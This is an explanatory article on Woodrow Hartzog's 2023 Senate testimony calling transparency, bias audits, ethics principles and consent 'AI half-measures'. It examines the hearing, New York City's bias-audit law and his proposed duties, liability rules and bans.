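# Woodrow Hartzog's 2023 Senate testimony on AI "half-measures"

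## The hearing and the central claim

On 12 September 2023 Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). He discussed four approaches that companies and lawmakers favoured at the time: telling people how AI systems work, reducing bias in them, adopting ethical principles, and giving individuals more control over their data. Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Woodrow Hartzog*, called these "AI half-measures". He thought all four were worth having but would not fully protect the public on their own. He asked Congress to add legal duties for the companies that build and use AI, liability for how they design it, and outright bans on some systems.

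Hartzog is a privacy law scholar, and he bases much of his argument about AI on what happened in that field. *A view from DC*, a column published by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, described him as "one of the U.S.'s most influential privacy scholars". He had written *Privacy's Blueprint* (2018), a book on the design of new technologies, and he and his co-author Evan Selinger had argued that no one can ever deploy face surveillance safely. He testified in a personal capacity, drawing on research with Neil Richards and Ryan Durrie of the Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law, a centre at Washington University in St. Louis where Hartzog is a fellow.

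### The hearing and the senators' framework

Hartzog testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. It was the subcommittee's third hearing on AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), lists two other witnesses: Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft, and William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

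The hearing was one of several AI policy events that week. According to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, it took place a day before the first "AI Insight Forum", a meeting that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had arranged. On the day of Hartzog's testimony, NVIDIA announced that it was endorsing the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. A different Senate subcommittee, on consumer protection, also held a hearing on 12 September, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2023). Hartzog listed transparency first among the measures he said would not be enough.

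Blumenthal and Hawley had a plan of their own on the table. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, they had released it the week before as a bipartisan framework for a US AI law. Blumenthal summed it up in his opening statement:

- a licensing regime, under which a company needs the government's permission before it engages in high-risk AI development
- an independent oversight body with expertise in AI, which would administer the law alongside existing agencies
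- national security limits, including export controls and sanctions, to keep China, Russia and other adversaries from using American AI to interfere in elections or violate human rights
- transparency about the limits and uses of AI models, including watermarks, notices when AI is in use, and access to data for researchers
- liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm, when a company's AI breaches privacy, violates civil rights or endangers the public

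CDIA, the consumer-data industry's trade association, also quotes the framework's heading on protecting consumers and children. Blumenthal also wanted "private rights of action", which let injured people sue instead of waiting for a regulator to act. He hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. A year later, the subcommittee was still taking testimony on AI oversight (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

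Only one element of this plan, transparency, is on Hartzog's list of half-measures, and he applauded the senators for bringing many different tools to bear. But he objected that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist at all. Blumenthal, who spoke repeatedly of "guardrails", included no outright ban on any kind of AI system in his summary.

### Where the term came from

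The argument started in privacy law. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on commercial surveillance, the business of tracking people and profiting from their data. In November the Cordell Institute (2022) submitted comments by Richards, Hartzog and Jordan Francis. They attacked "notice and choice", in which a company posts a privacy policy and treats a click on "I agree" as permission. In their view it overwhelms people and, worse, "manufactures consent", which lends legitimacy to practices that harm the people who clicked. They asked the FTC to base its rules on trust and loyalty instead. The later argument follows the same pattern, in which companies follow the rule, the harm continues, and the paperwork makes it look acceptable.

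The step to AI came in April 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published 34 questions about how to hold people accountable for AI systems. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the agency wanted to know which policies would support audits, assessments and certifications. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023), in *Comments of the Cordell Institute on AI Accountability*, replied on 12 June that a narrow focus on these tools would not produce accountable AI. They used the new term "AI half-measures" for rules built around transparency and bias mitigation, because such rules "provide the appearance of governance" but, in isolation, fail to promote human values or to make anyone liable for harm. Audits, assessments and certifications were "proxies" for the same aims, used by companies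 to show that they have been transparent or fair.

Hartzog's testimony followed exactly three months later and cites both sets of comments. The June list of half-measures was transparency, bias mitigation and ethics. The written testimony adds a fourth, individual control, which essentially revives the 2022 argument about notice and choice. Hartzog left individual control out of his spoken statement, presumably to save time. This was a real loss for the senators, who heard his prediction about AI with little of the history behind it. Individual control has the longest track record of the four, and Hartzog wrote that the procedural approach had been tried in privacy law for twenty-five years and had been "a spectacular failure".

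### What Hartzog claimed

In his written testimony, Hartzog says that the industry-led approaches are "vital, but they are not enough, whether individually or collectively". He argues that lawmakers must go further to bring AI within the rule of law and make sure that AI systems, and those who deploy them, deserve the public's trust.

Hartzog makes a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that each of these measures is necessary but insufficient, which neither of the company witnesses disputed. The stronger claim has two parts. The first is that Congress cannot solve the problem with half-measures even "collectively", because together they are still only procedures. The second is that relying on half-measures alone does damage, because they may give lawmakers "a false sense of security that they've done enough" and persuade the public that there is little to worry about. This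 second part is a political prediction that weak rules crowd out strong ones. The opposite could also happen, since a disclosure law might turn up the evidence that persuades Congress to pass a ban. Hartzog leaves room for something like this when he writes that procedural protections are not "wholly ineffective" and that they need substantive rules behind them.

Lawyers distinguish procedural rules, which set out steps to follow, from substantive rules, which limit what someone may do. Suppose a city wants to stop restaurants from making people ill. It could pass procedural rules that require every kitchen to log the temperature of its fridge, pay an inspector to check the log once a year, and hang the certificate on the door. A restaurant that keeps an honest log showing chicken at 15°C would have obeyed all of them. The city could instead pass a substantive rule that forbids restaurants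 to serve chicken that has sat above 5°C, whatever paperwork they have completed. The example also shows why Hartzog calls procedure necessary, since without the log nobody could tell whether the kitchen had broken the substantive rule.

A bias audit checks whether an AI system's results differ between groups, such as by race or sex. If a law only requires an employer to run the audit and publish the result, the employer can keep using a system that did badly. Hartzog told the senators that audits, assessments and certifications are needed "for data governance", but that industry uses them to turn the law into a box-checking exercise.

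Most of the substantive rules he had in mind are old. A duty of loyalty forbids someone with power over people who trust them from using it for their own gain and against those people's interests. Trustees have long owed this duty to the people whose money they manage. A duty of care requires reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and a duty of confidentiality restricts the sharing of information learned in confidence. A bright-line rule bans a defined practice outright, so courts and regulators don't have to weigh the costs and benefits each time. Licensing is harder to classify because applying for a permit is a procedure, but an agency that can refuse the permit sets a limit on what companies may release. Hartzog considered licensing a useful way to make companies prove themselves before they enter the market.

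### How the room received it

Smith spoke before Hartzog and had evidently seen his written testimony. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Smith told the senators near the end of his opening statement that Hartzog had said this was no time for half measures, and added, "He is right." In the next sentence, he urged them to go forward as they had recommended. He used Hartzog's phrase to endorse Blumenthal and Hawley's framework rather than Hartzog's own remedies.

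Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said of the witnesses' warnings against half measures, "I'm not sure what that means." AI is everywhere, she said, anybody can use it for any purpose, and other regulatory schemes already cover many of those purposes. Smith replied that "we have to define what's a full measure and what's a half measure", then bet that everyone could agree half measures were not good enough, though no one had yet settled what the term covered. Hirono moved on to disinformation after the Maui fires, and Hartzog did not get to answer her.

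Hartzog returned to half measures later, when Blumenthal asked the witnesses about AI fakes in election campaigns. He said a half measure is a step that lawmakers need to take but that is not enough on its own. It may create "the illusion that we've done enough", and it leaves companies making money in the same way as before. He called the last part "the pivotal point".

This part of the claim also gives Hirono a test for any proposed rule, which is whether it changes what is profitable. The test does not perfectly match the distinction between procedural and substantive rules. A ban on something that no company makes money from is substantive but would not affect anyone's business. A disclosure rule, though procedural, could affect a business considerably if it frightened customers away from a product. *Against AI Half Measures*, a 2025 paper by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, defines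 a half measure more loosely, as an action or policy "not forceful or decisive enough" for the risks that AI poses. It says half measures are often procedural but may instead be narrow in scope or lack real enforcement. This definition handles such cases better, but somebody has to judge what counts as forceful enough, which is more or less what Hirono was asking.

The witnesses' differences became clear when they discussed elections. Dally thought that disclosing AI content was much better than banning it. Smith gave the example of a real video of a presidential candidate, altered with AI to insert false words. He preferred relabelling the video to taking it down, because he thought removal would make companies into censors. Hartzog had told Senator Amy Klobuchar earlier that bright-line prohibitions on deceptive political ads were critical, within the limits of free expression. He told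 Blumenthal that he too was nervous about banning speech, but also worried that disclosure alone was a half measure. He proposed to target the financial incentives by limiting the surveillance advertising that helps such fakes spread. He acknowledged that free-speech law constrains the bright-line rules he prefers in this area.

Smith supported regulation that went well beyond audits and ethics statements. He called licences indispensable for the most advanced models and for certain high-risk uses, but said licensing would not address every issue. He also wanted an independent agency, and "safety brakes" on any AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on what exactly would need a licence, he said mostly the deployment of a model, and compared this to the aviation regulator certifying a new Boeing before an airline can fly it.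 He thought developers might also have to tell an authority when a training run begins and ends. But at the hearing Smith did not take up the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, or the prohibitions that Hartzog had listed a few minutes after him (emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing and social scoring).

Smith also did not commit Microsoft to anything it was not already doing. Hartzog had said that industry has no incentive "to leave money on the table for the good of society". Late in the session, Smith came close to answering him when he said that refusing to sell to people who would abuse others' rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". Microsoft might act on that principle, but nothing enforces it, so Smith's statement is an example of what Hartzog was warning about.

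Hawley asked Smith to commit on the spot to a higher minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was open to children from about 13, and to age checks that parents could rely on. Smith said he was happy to discuss the right age but would not announce a change without consulting his colleagues. He also argued that a chatbot could help an eighth grader with algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company with their children, Smith answered that he was not asking for trust and that this was why there would be a licensing obligation, but Hawley replied that no such obligation existed.

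## Why transparency, bias audits, ethics and consent fall short

All four half-measures rely on someone to act on information, whether it is a company's disclosure, an auditor's report of a disparity, an ethics board's advice against a product or a consent screen shown to a customer. Hartzog mostly questions whether that person has the power, or any reason, to act.

### Transparency

Transparency rules can require companies to disclose whether users are talking to a machine, what data went into a model, or how a system decided on a loan. In theory, people who learn this can challenge the decision, complain or use another company. Hartzog agrees that people have a right to know the basis for decisions about them, but he wrote that "transparency isn't always helpful to people without power". For example, a tenant who learns that software scored her application may have to accept it because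 she needs somewhere to live.

Hartzog draws on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, whose paper *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. The most telling is that seeing inside a system does not bring the power to govern it. Information changes nothing if nobody can use it, or if the people in charge don't mind exposure. A supermarket might drop a tool after a bad headline, but a data broker unknown to the public has little to fear from one. Companies can also disclose so much that nobody finds the damaging part. Transparency also leaves individuals to seek out the information, interpret it and compare systems. Some machine-learning systems are inscrutable even to the people who made them.

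Hartzog and colleagues suggest that lawmakers ask what they want to see, how seeing it will lead to understanding, and how understanding it will lead to change. They think people who analyse transparency usually leave out the last question.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses whether people should have a right to know that a "robot" generated the content they receive. Dally said yes in most cases. Smith said yes for audio, video and images, but was less sure about text that someone had drafted with AI's help. Hartzog said it depended on the context, but "absolutely yes" for anyone vulnerable to such content. When Kennedy asked for a straight answer, Hartzog said yes in many contexts. Kennedy then asked whether people should also know who owns the robot, and both Smith and Hartzog worried about anonymous speech. Kennedy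 and Senator Brian Schatz had a bill to create both rights, which Kennedy called "a good place to start".

Hartzog's own argument, which he didn't make in the exchange, is that a label informs the viewer but leaves the content just as profitable. A case from the Commerce subcommittee's hearing that afternoon shows another weakness. Senator Maria Cantwell described a family in Pierce County, Washington, who got a phone call in a faked version of their daughter's voice and a demand for $10,000. A label would have helped them a lot, but a scammer would not add one. Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, offered a partial answer in the U.S. Senate transcript: he wanted Congress to require every model that produces content to mark it automatically, and to supply a tool that detects the mark. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, warned that people can easily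 remove visible watermarks. He said labelling systems should not require personally identifiable information, to protect privacy, and that standards developers should consider how authoritarian governments might misuse the systems. Ananny and Crawford similarly list harm to vulnerable people among their ten limits.

### Bias mitigation

Rules on bias call for developers to find and reduce differences in how their systems treat groups of people. But someone must first decide what counts as fair. In hiring, auditors often use the "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb they call the four-fifths rule.

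Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the qualification it needs. A tool that picks exactly the qualified people selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Its impact ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so it fails the four-fifths rule. But it is fair under another common definition, which requires that equally qualified people have equal chances regardless of sex. The employer could make the tool pick 40 men and 40 women instead. This would raise the impact ratio to 1, but the tool would reject at least ten qualified men and select at least ten unqualified women.

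No useful tool can select these men and women at equal rates and also give equally qualified applicants equal chances. If it selects a share *t* of qualified people and a share *f* of unqualified people, regardless of sex, it selects 0.5*t* + 0.5*f* of the men and 0.3*t* + 0.7*f* of the women. These rates are equal only if *t* = *f*, which means the tool ignores qualifications.

Which definition is better depends on why fewer women have the qualification and whether the job really needs it, and mathematics can't settle either question. Hartzog quotes the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, who calls the choice of a definition "a political one". He wants lawmakers to make that choice, because companies left to themselves will pick definitions that suit them. Many bills don't go nearly that far. Hartzog and colleagues cite a 2023 California law that requires an inventory of the state's high-risk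 automated systems, including a description of the measures, "if any", to reduce the risk of bias. Apparently an agency that had taken no such measures could comply by saying so.

Hartzog's deeper objection is that a fair tool may still be a bad one. He writes that "accurate AI systems are, if anything, more dangerous", because they are more attractive to powerful people who can abuse them. He cites an article he wrote with Selinger about employers who read their workers' facial expressions, and the claim is convincing there. Managers could use an accurate emotion reader to identify employees who resent them, but would have little reason to buy one that is wrong half the time.

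Hartzog's claim is much less convincing in medicine. A skin-cancer detector that misses melanomas on dark skin harms people through its errors, and the obvious remedy is to make it more accurate. The difference is whether the system's user and the person being assessed want the same thing. Doctors and patients usually both want a correct diagnosis, but an insurer might use the same prediction to avoid covering sick people. Errors in surveillance also do harm, since police who trust a false match may arrest the wrong person. So Hartzog's claim holds for systems that give someone power over people with opposing interests, and he would have done better to limit it to them. He acknowledges elsewhere in the testimony that AI can help scientists solve hard problems.

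### Ethics and individual control

A company that adopts ethical principles promises to turn down some products and may set up an advisory board. Hartzog says this fails when nobody can punish the company for breaking its promise, or when the board has no power to stop anything. Companies then promise to avoid practices that aren't in their business model and keep quiet about the dubious tools that make them money. He also cites a March 2023 *Washington Post* article about technology firms laying off their ethicists as AI boomed.

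Companies broadly agree on what the principles should be. Hartzog and colleagues describe a Harvard review that found the same eight themes, including privacy, accountability and fairness, across 36 prominent sets of AI principles. American consumer law forbids deceptive practices, so a regulator could in theory pursue a company that broke a specific public promise. But that risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

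The 2025 essay is harsher about ethics than the testimony was. It describes transparency and bias mitigation as "foundational and stackable", meaning that lawmakers can build on them, but calls self-imposed standards "ineffective". It criticizes bills that only set up a committee to study AI on the same grounds, but cites a Connecticut working group as a counterexample. The group helped produce a bill on high-risk AI, which passed the state Senate in April 2024 but did not become law that year.

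Individual control covers consent requirements, rights over personal data, and ownership of one's work or likeness. These rules assume that people will refuse bad deals, but Hartzog argues that people "can only click on the options provided to them", and that companies design those options. They use "dark patterns", interfaces that steer people towards the choice the company wants. A consent rule can make this worse by giving companies that need a click a reason to hide risks that might deter people. Many people also have no real choice about using the system.

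Control over personal data has some value. Smith told the senators that Microsoft lets Americans see, correct and delete the data it holds about them, although only European law requires this. But Hartzog also objects that individual choices can add up to a bad result for everyone. For example, if enough people post photographs of their friends, a company can build a face database that includes many people who never consented.

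### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 combines three of the half-measures. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell applicants about the tool. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Its designers expected applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to buy fairer ones. But the law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor score, such as 0.3, and keep using the tool unless another discrimination law prohibits it.

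Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different obligations, and outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The researchers called this "null compliance".

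The published audits look good. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the 386 impact ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but under this disclosure rule, employers with bad results also have a strong reason to keep them private. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, and no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish.

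Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published up to early November 2024. The city kept no public repository that they knew of, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all such software falls under the law. Some employers posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results.

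They also found that many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and that the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule once the missing data was accounted for. In their worked example, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. If another 20 applicants left the question about sex blank, and all were women the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67.

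The law's measure for tools that score applicants is worse because it compares only the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median, but men might have the top 20 scores. An employer that interviews only those 20 applicants would see no women, and its audit would still report a perfect ratio of 1.

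Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The rules leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for Eticas.ai, a company that sells these audits, list difficulties with the law's metrics, the reliability of the data and the demographic groups the law covers in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025).

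Enforcement was weak as well. Wright and colleagues report that the law gave the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to investigate proactively, and they knew of no complaints by the time they published. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The department has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

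Defenders of audits can fairly reply that Local Law 144 is a badly drafted example. A central repository, a clearer scope and an active regulator would fix much of what these studies found. Those changes would still leave the law without a pass mark, the flaw most relevant to Hartzog's argument.

Some of these difficulties also arise outside New York. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access to data, disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and uncertainty about which fairness metric to use. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that regulators focus on specified uses such as hiring, while auditors pay too little attention to discovering new harms. Governments also have trouble finding out what AI they use. A state audit of New York City's own AI found that the city relied on its agencies to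 report their tools, according to City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine.

### Do half-measures delay stronger rules?

Hartzog's main historical example is facial recognition. In his account, lawmakers and industry first welcomed it while demanding transparency, ethical principles, less bias and consent. Meanwhile, companies scraped people's biometric data from the open web, claiming it was all "publicly available". Some large firms held back. Hartzog cites a *New York Times* article, published three days before the hearing, about facial recognition technology that Facebook and Google had not dared to release. He thought it unlikely that every company in an unregulated industry could hold out forever with so much money available. This is a good argument against relying on ethics, since one company without scruples is enough to build the database.

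This example is weaker evidence that half-measures caused the delay, because Hartzog offers no comparison showing that lawmakers would have acted sooner without them. His other example, the history of US privacy law, has the same problem. Lobbying and disagreements between the parties could also explain why Congress passed no comprehensive law. At the Commerce hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn said she had worked on one for a decade. At Hartzog's own hearing, Hawley said that leaving social media to big corporations had been "nearly an unmitigated disaster". Neither senator seems to have had a false sense of security.

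Local Law 144 provides better evidence that half-measures can mislead the public. Gerchick and colleagues found that early news reports described it as making companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The law didn't require this. Later coverage said that it had "largely failed", so the false impression doesn't seem to have lasted, and it didn't stop the city from passing stricter rules on other subjects. According to WilmerHale, the city council has now passed a ban on personalised pricing. This is the opposite of what Hartzog would predict, though one city's ban on a different practice hardly refutes him.

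Hartzog and colleagues suggest that weak rules could also do damage by legitimising the technology they regulate. They say a Maryland law on police use of facial recognition has this side effect, even if its limits are meaningful. That seems plausible, because it is harder to argue for a ban on something the state has just issued rules for. Still, without the law, Maryland's police could presumably have used facial recognition with fewer limits.

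### The case for disclosure and audits

The witnesses at the Commerce hearing wanted more than voluntary promises. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade association BSA, said best-practice documents were "not enough" and asked for legislation. She wanted companies to manage the risks of AI, assess the impact of high-risk uses such as hiring and health care every year, and certify publicly that they had done so. Krishnan compared documents about training data to nutrition labels and said outside auditors should be able to verify them, as they do financial statements. He also proposed a body to catalogue AI incidents and vulnerabilities, modelled on the computer emergency response team the US government set up after the 1988 Morris worm cyberattack.

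The best argument for such measures is that nobody can enforce a rule without knowing what happened. Wright and colleagues note that the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints would typically need to pursue one before it saw the kind of figures published online under Local Law 144. Courts need similar evidence to decide who is liable, and legislators need it to know which practices to restrict. Hartzog's own case against biased AI also relies on such evidence. He cites *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender and found that the systems' accuracy differed by skin colour and sex.

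Hartzog and colleagues accept much of this. They say that many transparency bills are sound policy, and that some require disclosure to the state, probably to inform later laws or help enforce existing ones. They also praise proposals that combine transparency with duties and individual rights. In his testimony, Hartzog asked Congress to protect the researchers and whistleblowers who expose abuses of AI.

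The remaining dispute is over what should happen after a bad result. Krishnan wanted auditors to give "the required assurance prior to deployment" of high-stakes systems. If a failed audit kept a system off the market, this requirement would limit what companies can sell. Espinel wanted companies to mitigate the risks they find, but in her opening statement she named no level of risk at which they would have to withdraw a product.

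New York could add such a limit to Local Law 144 by banning any hiring tool with an impact ratio below 0.8. The regulator could then use the published audits to enforce it. But the city would have to choose one definition of fairness. Unless it also tightened the rules on which tools the law covers, employers whose tools fell below the limit would have even more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

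## What Hartzog asked Congress to do instead

A pass mark for hiring tools would be a substantive rule, but it would address only bias, and Hartzog also wanted limits on systems that treat every group alike. Besides design liability, legal duties and bans, he asked Congress to make companies justify their systems before release and to help the people who uncover abuses. He gave the senators principles rather than a draft bill, and often didn't say who would enforce them. The 2025 essay by Hartzog and colleagues fills some of these gaps.

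To see what each rule would do, suppose a company sells software that films job interviews and scores applicants' facial expressions for "enthusiasm". A retail chain uses it to reject the lower-scoring half of 1,000 applicants. The software company also sells a milder version that scores only a transcript of the answers.

The facial version could satisfy all four half-measures. The chain tells applicants that software will score their faces. An auditor finds an impact ratio of 0.95 for both race and sex. The vendor publishes ethical principles and has an advisory board. Applicants tick a box to consent, and anyone who objects can apply elsewhere. But an applicant with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face, gets a low score and is rejected. The audit misses this because it compares only race and sex. Nobody has checked whether people who smile more are better at the work. Disability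 law might give her a claim against the chain, but she would first have to find out why she was rejected.

### Liability for design

Hartzog first recommended that lawmakers stop treating technology as neutral. He rejected the idea that there are "no bad AI systems, only bad AI system users", because every design makes some things easier. Facial recognition, for example, makes people easier to watch. So he wanted the law to apply to the companies that build these systems as well as those that use them. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether Congress should focus on the design of generative AI or on its outputs, he said both, but thought lawmakers had ignored design.

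He probably didn't need the philosophical premise. Courts have long made carmakers pay for dangerous designs without deciding whether cars are neutral.

Hartzog suggested two existing legal theories. One is defective design, which applies to the makers of products. When an injured person sues, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In the hiring example, the vendor already sells a transcript version, and the applicant with Parkinson's could argue that it would have judged her answers without penalising her face. That version could itself be defective if it garbled the words of people with speech impairments and then marked them down. But product liability mostly covers physical injury and property damage, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Congress would probably have to extend the law before anyone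 could use it over a lost job.

Under the other theory, a company breaks the law by supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of unfair or deceptive conduct. The FTC enforces this theory and could use it to pursue the vendor for what employers do with the software. Hartzog and colleagues give the FTC's case against Kochava, which sold precise location data, as an example. The FTC alleged that buyers could track people to sensitive places and expose them to stigma or violence. In May 2023 a federal judge found this theory plausible but held that the FTC hadn't alleged that consumers were suffering or likely to suffer such harm. A case against the hiring vendor could fail in the same way unless the FTC had evidence about real applicants.

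### Loyalty, care and confidentiality

These duties would bind companies that build or deploy AI when people are vulnerable to those companies, usually because the company knows much more than they do. Hartzog called the duties "non-negotiable", meaning a company could not escape them by getting someone to click "I agree". A duty of confidentiality would bar the hiring vendor from selling interview videos to a data broker, and a duty of care might require it to test the software on people with facial paralysis.

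Hartzog has worked most on the duty of loyalty. He and his colleagues want lawmakers to introduce it through a "loyalty two-step". Lawmakers would begin with a general rule against companies acting in substantial conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. This rule would be fairly permissive, but it would catch the worst betrayals, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. Legislators and courts would then add specific rules where the temptation to exploit people is strongest. With health data, for example, they could be strict about marketing and more permissive about medical research in the public interest. According to the essay, lawmakers have usually developed loyalty obligations this way.

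The essay recommends that the general rule use the wording of section 2411 of the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill dated 27 July 2023. The section would have forbidden a company to process personal data or design technology in a way that "substantially conflicts with the best interests of a person". The conflict had to concern the person's data or their experience on a platform the company owned or controlled.

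Most of the bill applied only to dominant platforms. But its privacy rules applied to companies of any size, so small companies that sold generative AI tools would have had to follow them, though they would not have needed a licence, as Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* explains. The bill did not become law. AGORA's archive of AI legislation lists it as defunct in the entry *Sec. 2412. Duty of Care, Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023*, which also summarises the bill's duty of care, covering discrimination in access to jobs, credit and education.

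Section 2411 is hard to apply to hiring. Applicants want to get the job, and an employer required to serve that interest could never reject anyone. A court would more likely let the chain use the interview to choose its staff, but forbid it from studying applicants' faces for nervousness to work out who would accept the lowest wage. On that reading, the duty of loyalty would leave both versions of the software on the market and limit what else companies did with the recordings.

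The duty of care would do more for the applicant with Parkinson's, but lawmakers can easily reduce it to a set of procedures. Connecticut's 2024 bill, for instance, presumed that companies had taken reasonable care if they completed the required assessments and notices, although an opponent could try to prove otherwise.

### The dispute over information fiduciaries

The duty of loyalty is closely related to an older proposal by Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale. He argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those that doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that this would solve even the problems Balkin had in mind. They argued that it could work only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", undermining the basic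 principles of fiduciary law, or both (quoted in the LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*). Directors are supposed to run a company for its shareholders, and what is good for shareholders may be bad for users.

In *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, the law professor Tamara Piety agreed that the conflict is fundamental, because these companies sell users' attention. She also found the proposal's supporters "a bit fuzzy" about how to reconcile the two sets of duties.

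Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors' duties to shareholders already assume the company will obey the law. If Congress created a duty to users, directors would have to respect it, just as they respect limits on pollution. This seems right as a matter of law. Firms that manage other people's money already owe duties to their clients while earning profits for their shareholders.

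The commercial conflict would remain, however. A company that makes its money by keeping people scrolling would breach a serious duty of loyalty every day, so courts would have to either weaken the duty or force the company to make money another way. Hartzog wants the second result, and he told the senators that loyalty was the "most direct way to target business models" that betray people's trust.

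The two-step approach partly answers the complaint about vagueness, because the specific rules would eventually specify what companies can't do, but companies would have to guess until someone writes them. Hartzog and colleagues think the flexibility justifies this uncertainty. They point out that the FTC has applied its old, general rules against unfair and deceptive practices to privacy policies and weak data security, uses nobody could have foreseen when Congress wrote those rules.

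Khan and Pozen also worried that Balkin's proposal would encourage "an enervating complacency" about the power of online platforms and lead people to give up on stronger regulation. This is almost exactly Hartzog's complaint about half-measures, but it is directed at a proposal similar to the duty of loyalty, his own favourite remedy. He can reply that he wants a duty of loyalty alongside bans and licensing. But Khan and Pozen were also concerned about the platforms' huge market share, and nothing Hartzog proposed in his testimony would directly reduce it.

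The two sides later came closer to agreeing. In 2022, FTC chair Lina Khan called for substantive limits on data use instead of procedural protections, and cited an article by Hartzog and Richards.

Hartzog and colleagues want both regulators and private individuals to enforce these duties. Individuals who sue over privacy in federal court must show a concrete harm, and they often can't. The essay argues that a duty of loyalty would help because courts can treat the exploitation of a trusting relationship as a harm in itself. It also recommends holding executives personally responsible. In a case about poor data security at Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, the FTC imposed continuing obligations on the chief executive as well as the company.

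### Bans

Hartzog's written testimony has a longer list of bans than the one he read aloud:

- emotion recognition
- "unconstrained" facial recognition
- predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them
- remote biometric identification in social spaces, such as recognising passers-by from their faces
- social scoring, which rates people on their general behaviour
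- fully automated hiring and firing

He also wanted Congress to prohibit most uses of personal data beyond the purpose for which a company collected it. Under his proposal, companies could not share most personal data with third parties and would have to protect it from scraping.

A ban applies to anyone who builds or uses the forbidden system, and a regulator only has to prove that they did. The facial version of the hiring software would be banned no matter how good its audit was. The transcript version would stay legal if a recruiter made the decisions, but not if the software rejected applicants on its own. The chain might then pay one recruiter to approve 500 rejections in an hour and say that a human had decided. The transcript version may also count as emotion recognition if it scores enthusiasm from an applicant's choice of words, but the vendor could rename the score "communication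 style" and argue that it doesn't.

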